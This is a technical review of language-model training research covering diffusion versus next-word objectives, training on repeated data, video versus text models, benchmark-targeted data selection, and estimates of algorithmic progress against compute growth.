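| Objective | Compute multiple | Average on six multiple-choice tests | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 1 | 56.9 | 62.9 |
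| Masked diffusion | 14 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| Uniform noise | 23 | 47.1 | 65.8 |
| Hybrid | 32 | 41.1 | 33.4 |

The model trained with uniform noise had a worse loss than the next-word and masked models, yet it scored highest on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This is a good reason not to rank objectives by loss alone, especially since each kind of diffusion has its own upper bound, but it is weaker evidence that training with uniform noise improves mathematical ability more. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a lead of 2.9 points could easily be chance. All the models had also been fine-tuned on 385,000 worked examples, and they wrote their test answers from left to right, one token at a time. On the six multiple-choice tests, which were run before any fine-tuning, next-word prediction led on all six, by about ten points on average.

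### Does uniform noise scale better?

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, make the most optimistic case for uniform noise. Left-to-right order tells a network a lot about how text works. Masked diffusion removes that help, and uniform noise removes even the information about which tokens are damaged. The resulting task is harder, so small models do badly at it, but a large enough network might make up for the missing guidance.

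To test this, they fitted scaling laws to 510 runs, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for diffusion. Loss fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.0522}$ for uniform noise and $C^{-0.0496}$ for masking. Uniform noise had a 3.2% higher loss than masking at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but only 1.7% higher at $10^{21}$. They also trained a 10-billion-parameter model with uniform noise, using $10^{22}$ FLOP, and its loss was close to their forecast.

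This is fairly good evidence about the two kinds of noise, but it isn't a test against next-word prediction. von Rütte and colleagues didn't train next-word models. They took the curves for those models from other papers, which used different text and tokenizers, and they acknowledge that the losses aren't directly comparable. Exponents also vary a great deal between studies. For masked diffusion, von Rütte and colleagues found an exponent of 0.0496, while Wang's is 0.0659. That difference is four times as large as the one between objectives in Wang's experiments, so comparing exponents from different papers can't show that one objective will overtake another.

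### When training repeats the text

All the comparisons so far used plenty of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* trained 100 models with each objective on only 25 to 100 million different tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, next-word prediction reached its lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes, and then began to overfit. Diffusion was still improving after 500 passes, when its loss was 3.55. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so diffusion's advantage may have been larger.

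The researchers also estimated $R^{*}$, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, at about 31 for next-word prediction and 494 for diffusion. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 100 passes over a text then help a next-word model as much as one pass over about 31 times as much new text. For a diffusion model, the equivalent is one pass over about 91 times as much.

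Diffusion needs a lot of compute to benefit from this. The compute at which it overtakes next-word prediction grew as $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much unique text raises the threshold about 150-fold. For a trillion unique tokens, the fitted formula gives about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or 75,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, and a later result suggests that the formula may overestimate the threshold.

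That result comes from *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a diffusion model and a next-word predictor, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model overtook the next-word predictor on coding tests within roughly $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while the formula puts the crossover at about $10^{24}$. The formula concerns loss on web text, so the two figures needn't match, but a gap this wide shows how uncertain the threshold is.

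Ni and colleagues also varied the amount of unique text while keeping the total, including repeats, at 96 billion tokens. A one-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-word model trained on 1.5 billion. With much more unique text, next-word prediction stayed ahead until the end of training.

In one experiment on a billion unique tokens repeated 96 times, increasing model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters made the next-word models worse and the diffusion models better, so in this setting, whether a larger model helped depended on the training objective.

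### Is the advantage really due to diffusion?

Next-word models overfit when trained repeatedly on the same text, but methods other than diffusion can also prevent this. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. They tried two standard remedies on the next-word models: stronger weight decay, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

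| Training method | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-word prediction with randomly hidden input tokens | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-word prediction with five times the usual weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-word prediction with 10% dropout | 51.3 |

Hiding part of the input gave a next-word model almost all of diffusion's gain, and ordinary dropout gave more than twice as much. If this holds in general, the earlier comparisons mostly showed that next-word prediction needs different settings when training on repeated text. Kim and colleagues' results with heavy weight decay also suggest this.

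The other two studies disagree. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, neither dropout nor hiding input tokens brought next-word prediction close to diffusion, but training on 16 different token orders did, which suggests that the variety of orders is what helps. Ni and colleagues found that noise and dropout helped next-word models but didn't close the gap.

The results may conflict partly because the studies applied dropout to different layers. The dropout that failed was in the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also found that it did little for test scores. Theirs worked in the other layers. On the other hand, diffusion learns slowly, so 120 passes may have been too few to show its full benefit. A fair test would tune dropout and weight decay for both objectives and continue training until neither improves.

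### Training on both objectives at once

A single network can learn both next-word prediction and masked diffusion, because only the input and the direction of attention have to change. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, extended their earlier BabyLM work by training 50 models, each with 470 million parameters, on a mixture of the two. Each model processed 32 billion tokens, in 1 to 128 passes over the same text. The scores below are for the models used as next-word predictors, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

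| Passes over the text | Next-word only | Best mixture | Next-word share of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

When the training text was fresh, adding diffusion made little difference to how well the model performed as a next-word predictor. With 128 passes over the same text, it doubled the model's score. Samuel and Charpentier suggest choosing the mixture so that next-word training accounts for about 16 of the passes, few enough to avoid overfitting. However, they used the ordinary level of weight decay, so stronger weight decay might have produced some of the gain at 128 passes without diffusion.

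When training data was not repeated much, models trained almost entirely on next-word prediction also did better than pure diffusion models at using the text on both sides of a gap. A small amount of diffusion training was enough to teach them to do this. Studies of span filling had similarly found that next-word prediction helps a model learn another objective quickly.

### The largest diffusion models

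Diffusion models have grown quickly. LLaDA, from 2025, has 8 billion parameters, and its successor LLaDA2.0 comes in versions with 16 billion and 100 billion. Nvidia's Nemotron-TwoTower, from 2026, has 30 billion, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Kimi K3 still has about 28 times as many parameters as the largest of these. Most of the recent large diffusion models write blocks of 4 to 32 tokens one after another, which is a partial return to left-to-right prediction.

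Some diffusion language models score about as well on published tests as next-word models of similar size. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that LLaDA roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues cite reports that diffusion models with downloadable weights generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-word models of comparable accuracy, and that commercial ones are up to 10 times as fast. A developer might reasonably pay more for training to get that speed.

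These results show that next-word prediction isn't the only way to train a capable model with billions of parameters, but we can't calculate from them how much more or less compute diffusion needs for the same performance. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of their own data, so its scores depend on that data as well as on the training objective. Other diffusion models build on next-word predictors. Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, started as a trained next-word model, and Nemotron-TwoTower uses a pretrained next-word network to read the preceding text.

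## The same objective on different data: video, raw text and selected text

Besides comparing next-token prediction with diffusion on the same text, researchers have tested next-token prediction on different data. On images and video, loss falls with compute as smoothly as it does on text, yet video models have not gained anything like the general reasoning ability of language models. The choice of text can also triple a language model's score on a test of general knowledge, even when model size and the number of training tokens stay the same.

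### Power laws for images and video

A few months after GPT-3, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether scaling laws were specific to language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), they trained transformers to predict the next token of pictures, videos and mathematics problems. They turned a picture into a sequence by listing the red, green and blue values of its pixels row by row, so a 32 by 32 picture became 3,072 tokens. For video, they compressed each frame into 256 tokens, so a clip of 16 frames became 4,096 tokens.

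For each kind of data, the loss followed the same formula:

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the unavoidable loss, like $E$ in the Chinchilla formula.

| Data | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fall in avoidable loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Pictures, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% |

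For text, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives about 34%. The studies used different networks and tokenizers, so small differences between their results mean little, but next-token prediction on video clearly improves with more compute.

A smooth power law is therefore a poor sign of growing intelligence. The billion-parameter models predicted 8-by-8-pixel pictures almost perfectly, and nobody would expect such a model to reason. Predicting pictures still taught the models something useful. After fine-tuning to classify images, larger models made fewer errors, even at sizes where the loss on pictures had almost stopped falling.

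The mathematics models show how training data can limit a model. Larger models did better on problems harder than those they had trained on, but mainly because they were better at the training problems. Among models that did equally well on the training problems, the larger ones did no better on the harder problems.

### Why video might teach less than text

*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) gives two possible explanations for the success of language models. They may acquire their abilities much as people do, by applying a simple learning method to observations of the world, or they may copy the results of human thinking from what people have written, which Levine calls "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The second explanation would explain the weaker results from video, because a video model has to work out its own representations of the world, while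 a language model can copy those that people have already developed.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Levine describes a camera pointing out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could predict the scene better by learning how people behave in crowds, or by learning about ice particles in clouds. It could keep improving at one of these for a very long time without learning about the rest of the scene. Writers have already chosen what a language model learns about, because they mostly write about what matters to people.

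Henighan and colleagues' fits put the unavoidable loss for video at roughly 1 nat per token, or 1.4 bits. A clip of 16 frames, each only 64 by 64 pixels before compression, then contains about 5,900 bits that no model could predict. At Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter, that is as much information as in some 4,500 characters of English, or about 800 words. Few people would need that many words to describe what happens in the clip. The culprit's name accounts for only three bits in a detective novel, and an equally important event in a video is surrounded by far more irrelevant detail.

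Levine's comparison isn't controlled, because leading video models differ from language models in more than their data. Many use diffusion, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* explains that such models generate a whole video at once instead of frame by frame. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann's research group combined diffusion with next-token generation because the simpler approach soon produced images that looked like noise. The controlled test by Henighan and colleagues kept next-token prediction but used only about 100 hours of video.

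Developers may also have put less effort into video. *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out that text and video are both abundant online but that researchers have not used them equally. If effort is the main difference, video models should catch up as developers invest more in them.

### Reasoning in video models

The best-known evidence that video models are catching up comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the video model Veo 3 a picture to use as its first frame and a written instruction. It could outline objects, remove backgrounds, show which objects float and complete symmetrical patterns, though it hadn't been trained for most of these tasks. In another test, it had to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5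 mazes in at least one of ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was released only a few months earlier.

Allowing ten tries makes the model look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per try would be enough, because

$$1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 0.78$$

The result therefore shows that Veo 3 can solve mazes, but not that it usually does.

Veo 3 also gets some help from a language model, which rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their tests. It probably didn't solve the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 when the researchers typed out the small mazes as characters.

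In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared how quickly a video model and a language model learn new tasks. They added a small number of trainable parameters to each and taught both to solve puzzles, presented in each model's own format. The video model needed fewer examples on tests that included grid puzzles, route planning and visual games. Video pretraining evidently teaches some things that carry over to new tasks, though these puzzles depend heavily on spatial patterns, where video should help most.

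Video models are weaker at tasks with many dependent steps. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Veo 3 did fairly well over short sequences but poorly on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading models succeeded on less than 25% of tasks that required logically grounded videos, and on almost none that required interaction.

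*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) covers 27 kinds of task, and the best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100. Middling scores were likely because the benchmark included a kind of task only if at least one leading model solved an easy example and at least one failed. The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. Models changed objects that should have stayed the same and made moves that broke a puzzle's rules. The later steps of diffusion mostly refined the model's first guess and seldom corrected it.

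*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) compared video models with coding agents on 500 visual tasks. Both received the same first frame and instruction, but the agents wrote a program to draw the video.

| System | All tasks | Perception | Changing objects over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
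| Best video model | 0.670 | 0.488 | 0.840 |

The best video model was trained with reinforcement learning on these kinds of tasks, while Veo 3.1, which wasn't, scored 0.309. The agents' lead was smallest for changing objects over time, which a model can see directly in videos. It was largest for perception, partly because a program can measure the pixels of a picture exactly. The agents also had tools, post-training and up to 30 minutes per task, so we can't credit their lead to pretraining on text alone.

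### One puzzle as pictures and as symbols

A simpler experiment comes closer to isolating the form of the data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, trained models from scratch on videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Each video started with a solved cube and showed the nine turns specified in the prompt. Only three of the six faces were visible at a time, so stickers disappeared from view and came back later. A model had to keep track of the hidden stickers to colour the cube correctly.

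The most successful models generated compressed frames one at a time, each from the earlier ones, using a form of diffusion within each frame. The largest had a billion parameters and, after about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of training, coloured every visible sticker correctly in 83.7% of the frames that followed a turn.

The researchers then represented the same 12 visible stickers as symbols instead of pictures. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters, trained with about $7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, got all 12 right 94% of the time after 20 turns. It did better than the model trained on pictures, even though the sequence was longer and it used about a 400th of the compute.

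Some of this advantage comes from having less to learn, since the small transformer didn't have to draw a cube. Its network and loss were different too. But a written description also spares a language model from drawing a scene, which is Levine's point about text. When Guo and colleagues gave a small video model extra training on the symbols, with the same number of videos, the share of frames it got right rose from 31.1% to 67.3%.

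Loss was a misleading measure of accuracy here. After 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41.0% for the smaller model. The larger model had probably improved at drawing details that don't depend on the hidden stickers.

The experiment supports only part of Levine's argument. It suggests that a model learns far more efficiently from data that leave out irrelevant detail. But sticker colours contain no record of human thought, so the result can't show whether text also helps because people write down their reasoning. Malach's experiment with multiplication is better evidence that it does, since a fairly simple network learned to multiply when the training text included every step. Videos seldom show the steps of an argument or a calculation, unless someone in them is speaking or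 writing.

### Choosing text that resembles the tests

Text from different sources also differs in what it can teach, and researchers can measure this while holding the objective and the amount of text fixed. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected web documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests. Their method has four steps:

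1. An existing network turns each question, and each of 10 million sampled documents, into a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
2. For each question, a program ranks the documents by similarity.
3. Each document's score is the best rank it achieved for any question.
4. A small classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these documents and then scores the whole collection. The researchers keep the highest-scoring documents, usually until they have 10% of all the tokens.

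Suppose a biology lesson ranks 1st in relevance to a science question and 900th for a question about everyday life, while a general magazine article ranks 40th and 50th. The lesson comes first by best rank, but the article comes first by average rank. Models trained on documents that were very relevant to at least one question averaged 62.2% on the tests, while models trained on documents moderately relevant to many questions averaged 58.2%.

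The researchers trained 53 models on each selection of text, more than 500 in all, with compute budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. They fitted curves for the average score on ten tests and used the curves to calculate each rival selection's compute multiple. They didn't compare training losses, because simple text gives a low loss whether or not a model learns anything useful from it.

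| Rival selection | Multiple on RefinedWeb | Multiple on Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality text | Not applicable | 2.8 |

RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC are large collections of web text. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter that selects text that resembles simple explanations on Reddit and examples of good answers to instructions. The paper reports an overall multiple of 2.1 over this filter.

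The benefit of selection varied greatly between tests. On Nemotron-CC, training without selection took 10.4 times as much compute to match the new method on ARC-Easy's school science questions, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model understands ambiguous sentences. This is probably because science facts are concentrated in certain documents, whereas almost any English text helps a model learn how sentences work.

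The researchers also selected text for one test at a time. In this experiment, every model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens by next-word prediction.

| Test used to select the text | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 15.6 | 28.7 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 25.3 | 53.0 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 40.4 | 48.9 |

The first model was good at choosing the ending of a story but barely better than chance on MMLU's exam questions. On TriviaQA, scores ranged from 15.6 to 48.8 depending on the training text. In the GPT-3 series, a similar rise took about 19 times as many parameters, though OpenAI may have run the test differently.

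### Selection, scale and synthetic text

Strict selection is most useful when compute is scarce. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share of text to keep, as a percentage, was roughly

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

With $10^{20}$ FLOP, the best tested choice was to train on the top 3% of the text, and with $10^{23}$ it was the top 30%. If the formula held at larger budgets, a developer with about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP should keep all the text. The researchers warn that a different formula might fit better near that limit. Still, larger models seem able to learn from text that would be a poor use of compute when training a smaller model.

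Large models also need so much training text that developers can't discard much of it. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, while leading developers train on 15 trillion or more. To make up the difference, developers can repeat the selected text, which becomes less useful with each pass, or generate more with another model.

Microsoft's phi-1 was an early success for training on selected text in 2023. This programming model had only 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and textbook-style material, some of which was generated by GPT-3.5. It solved about half of the HumanEval programming problems. But the small amount of compute used to train phi-1 doesn't include what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. Some of phi-1's ability may therefore have come from the larger model's scale, through the text it generated.

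Nemotron-CC uses synthetic text on a much larger scale. Of its 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are web documents that a language model has rephrased. In the Apple experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion unselected tokens averaged 64.9% with Nemotron-CC and 63.3% with RefinedWeb. On MMLU, it scored 60.8% and 54.6%. The differences can't be credited to rephrasing alone, because Nemotron-CC also contains fewer near-duplicates. The researchers had also removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, but only from RefinedWeb, since the usual check for shared phrases misses rephrased text.

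### Does selection only teach to the test?

Training on text chosen for its resemblance to test questions might raise scores without making a model more capable in general. The simplest way this could happen is through leaked answers, but they don't seem to explain the Apple results. When the researchers selected text using questions from the tests' training sets, the average score was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% when they deliberately used the test questions themselves.

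Similarity of subject and wording is harder to rule out. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured it by comparing how often words appear in the training text and in a test. If $q(w)$ is a word's share of the test and $p(w)$ its share of the training text, their measure is

$$-\sum_{w} q(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

A test might contain only two words, "cell" and "energy", used equally often. The result would be 10 bits if each made up one in 1,024 words of the training text, and 12 bits if each made up one in 4,096. A lower result means the training text matches the test more closely.

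The researchers trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters on four collections of text. On all ten tests, models tended to score higher when the words in their training collection more closely matched those in the test. No collection was best on every test, so the "quality" of a text depends partly on the test. FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, led on science questions, while the older and less selective C4 led on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

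Kim and colleagues then took FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another of the four collections, and kept the fifth of each that best matched seven of the tests. A model with 1.34 billion parameters averaged 61.9% on those tests when trained on the selection from FineWeb-Edu, compared with 59.1% when trained on a random selection. The gain was mostly confined to those seven tests. On four others, the average rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

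Copied test questions explain little of the gain from selection. On DCLM, selection raised the target average by 4.1 points. When the researchers removed documents that shared long phrases with the tests, then selected and trained again, the gain was still 3.4 points. The match in words is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from a text. It ignores word order, and it failed to rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar and arithmetic.

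Selection looks better in the Apple study when the target is broad. The study also selected text to resemble 39 other tests, then measured scores on the ten standard ones.

| Text selected from RefinedWeb | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| To resemble the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To resemble the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| By DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

With no selection, the model averaged 63.3 on the ten tests. Selecting for the 39 other tests therefore gave about half the improvement that selecting for the ten themselves did, so some of the benefit carries over to new questions. But selecting for the ten tests left the model two points behind DCLM-Baseline on the other 39. The compute multiple of 2.1 was measured on the same ten tests that guided the selection, so it overstates the gain in general ability.

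Training a model on data that resembles the test isn't entirely a fault if the developer wants it to do particular tasks. A company that needs a model to answer science questions should train it on science. But it is a mistake to assume that the resulting gain applies to every task.

### What the content of data explains

The content of the training data helps explain which abilities a model gains. The model trained on text selected for HellaSwag and the one trained on text selected for TriviaQA had the same objective, size and number of training tokens, so none of these can explain their opposite strengths. The content of a text may also explain why networks trained on it with different objectives learn much the same things.

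The results from video count against the strongest forms of both the prediction view and the scale view, which expect broad ability to develop from next-word training at large scale even on unsuitable data. They fit better with the view that scale works only under the right conditions. But they aren't decisive, because the leading video models use other objectives and nobody has trained a pure next-token video model at the scale of the leading language models.

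Selecting among web pages reduces the compute needed by a factor of perhaps two to five, which is small next to the 1,400-fold range in compute across the GPT-3 series. Replacing pictures with symbols reduced it by a factor of several hundred, though only on one puzzle. The most important choice of data may therefore have been to use text rather than video, and even unselected web pages have that advantage.

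## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Language models improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because they found methods that use it more efficiently. Researchers have tried to measure the two contributions from the historical record and by retraining older designs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from compute, but some of the most important new methods help mainly at large scale, so any exact split depends on how it is calculated.

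### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of training compute an older reference method would need to match a model's result. It equals the compute actually used to train the model, multiplied by the factor by which better methods reduced the compute needed.

Suppose one team trains a model with $10^{21}$ FLOP. A few years later, a second team uses ten times as much compute and has methods that reach any given loss with a quarter of the compute. The second team's effective compute is

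$$10 \times 4 \times 10^{21} = 4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If a second team uses 10 times as much compute as the first and methods that are 4 times as efficient, its effective compute is 40 times the first team's. Because the two factors multiply, researchers often divide the credit using logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 4 is 0.60, so compute gets 62% of the credit and better methods get 38%.

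"Methods" covers the design of the network, the optimiser and the balance between model size and the amount of training text. In most studies it also covers better training data, because the researchers can't separate its effect from that of the other methods. The example also relies on the assumption that the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of four at every scale.

### An estimate from 231 models

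Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. Each model had a perplexity score on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The researchers fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each passing year has the same effect as adding parameters and text. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every $T$ months, a model trained with compute $C$ after $t$ years has an effective compute of

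$$C \times 2^{12t/T}$$

Their preferred estimate of $T$ is 8.4 months, so methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a $T$ of 14.3 months implies a 190-fold gain in efficiency, and a $T$ of 4.5 months implies a 17-million-fold gain.

By Ho and colleagues' central extrapolation, better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. By this estimate, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

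They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit among the factors. The technique adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers the predicted perplexity.

| Models compared | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
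| LSTM (2016) and transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The study's main finding is that scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement. That range matches the spread across such pairs and isn't a margin of error for a single estimate.

Developers often introduced new methods and larger models together, so a statistical fit to the historical record can't easily separate their effects on the loss. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the research group behind much of the 2024 study, accepts that this is false. It cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

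### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the improvements directly. They trained a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimiser, the method of encoding token order, and normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

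The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but when the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, they found a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying published gains would therefore overstate progress almost threefold.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Together with the improvements they had tested, these account for a gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

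### Transformers against recurrent networks

Most of the missing gain may come from the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to predict the next token of the same web text, using the same tokenizer and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

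The fitted curves are

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

Setting the two losses equal shows how the compute multiple $k$ grows with the transformer's compute:

$$k \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the LSTM's disadvantage by about 2.4. The advantage from later refinements to the transformer doesn't grow this way. Reversing four of them at once lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. The steeper curve seems to come from the transformer itself.

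The earlier comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests one reason. Their LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, so longer passages might have widened the gap. But they trained their LSTM by sending corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have unfairly disadvantaged it.

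Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023, and so account for a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs.

| Change | Compute multiple in 2023 | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

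The Chinchilla figure is probably too high, because the calculation uses the published constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4. The transformer accounts for most of the gain either way.

The extrapolation is a bigger worry. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, so the curves have to be extended by a factor of about 65,000. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, because developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, but they only weakly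 support an estimate of its size in 2023.

Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at only 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Part of the disagreement comes from their formula, which lowers a transformer's loss by a fixed percentage whatever its size. This keeps the estimated advantage nearly constant, at 6.6 for $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2 for $10^{25}$, so they could not have found an advantage that grows much with scale.

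### Why there is no clean split

If a method's benefit grows with compute, the credit it gets depends on whether we add the method or the extra compute first. The following table uses invented round numbers, similar in size to those Gundlach and colleagues report. It shows the effective compute of four models, meaning the compute an LSTM would need to match each one.

| | Small budget | Budget a million times larger |
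|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Transformer | 8 | 1,000,000,000 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer raises effective compute a billion-fold. If developers change the network first, the transformer contributes a factor of 8, which is 10% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If they increase compute first, it contributes a factor of 1,000, or 33%. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them, as Shapley values do, gives the transformer 22%, but the average is only a convention for dividing a gain that required both changes.

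A related problem is that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with ever more compute. The developer's methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers and show no improvement from year to year. The developer has invented nothing, so the 63% comes from using more compute on a network that gains more from it than an LSTM does.

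Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the improvements since LSTMs might increase efficiency by a factor of only about 20. A team with little compute can therefore copy every modern method and still get a small fraction of the gain that a leading company does.

These experiments also complicate the argument that scale alone would have been enough. LSTMs kept improving with compute, which is consistent with that argument. But if the fitted curves hold, a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed over a thousand times as much compute by 2023 to match an early transformer trained with a good balance of model size and amount of text.

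### Estimates in late 2026

Estimates that Epoch AI collected of how quickly training methods improve range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its own best guess is about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. In one of its examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

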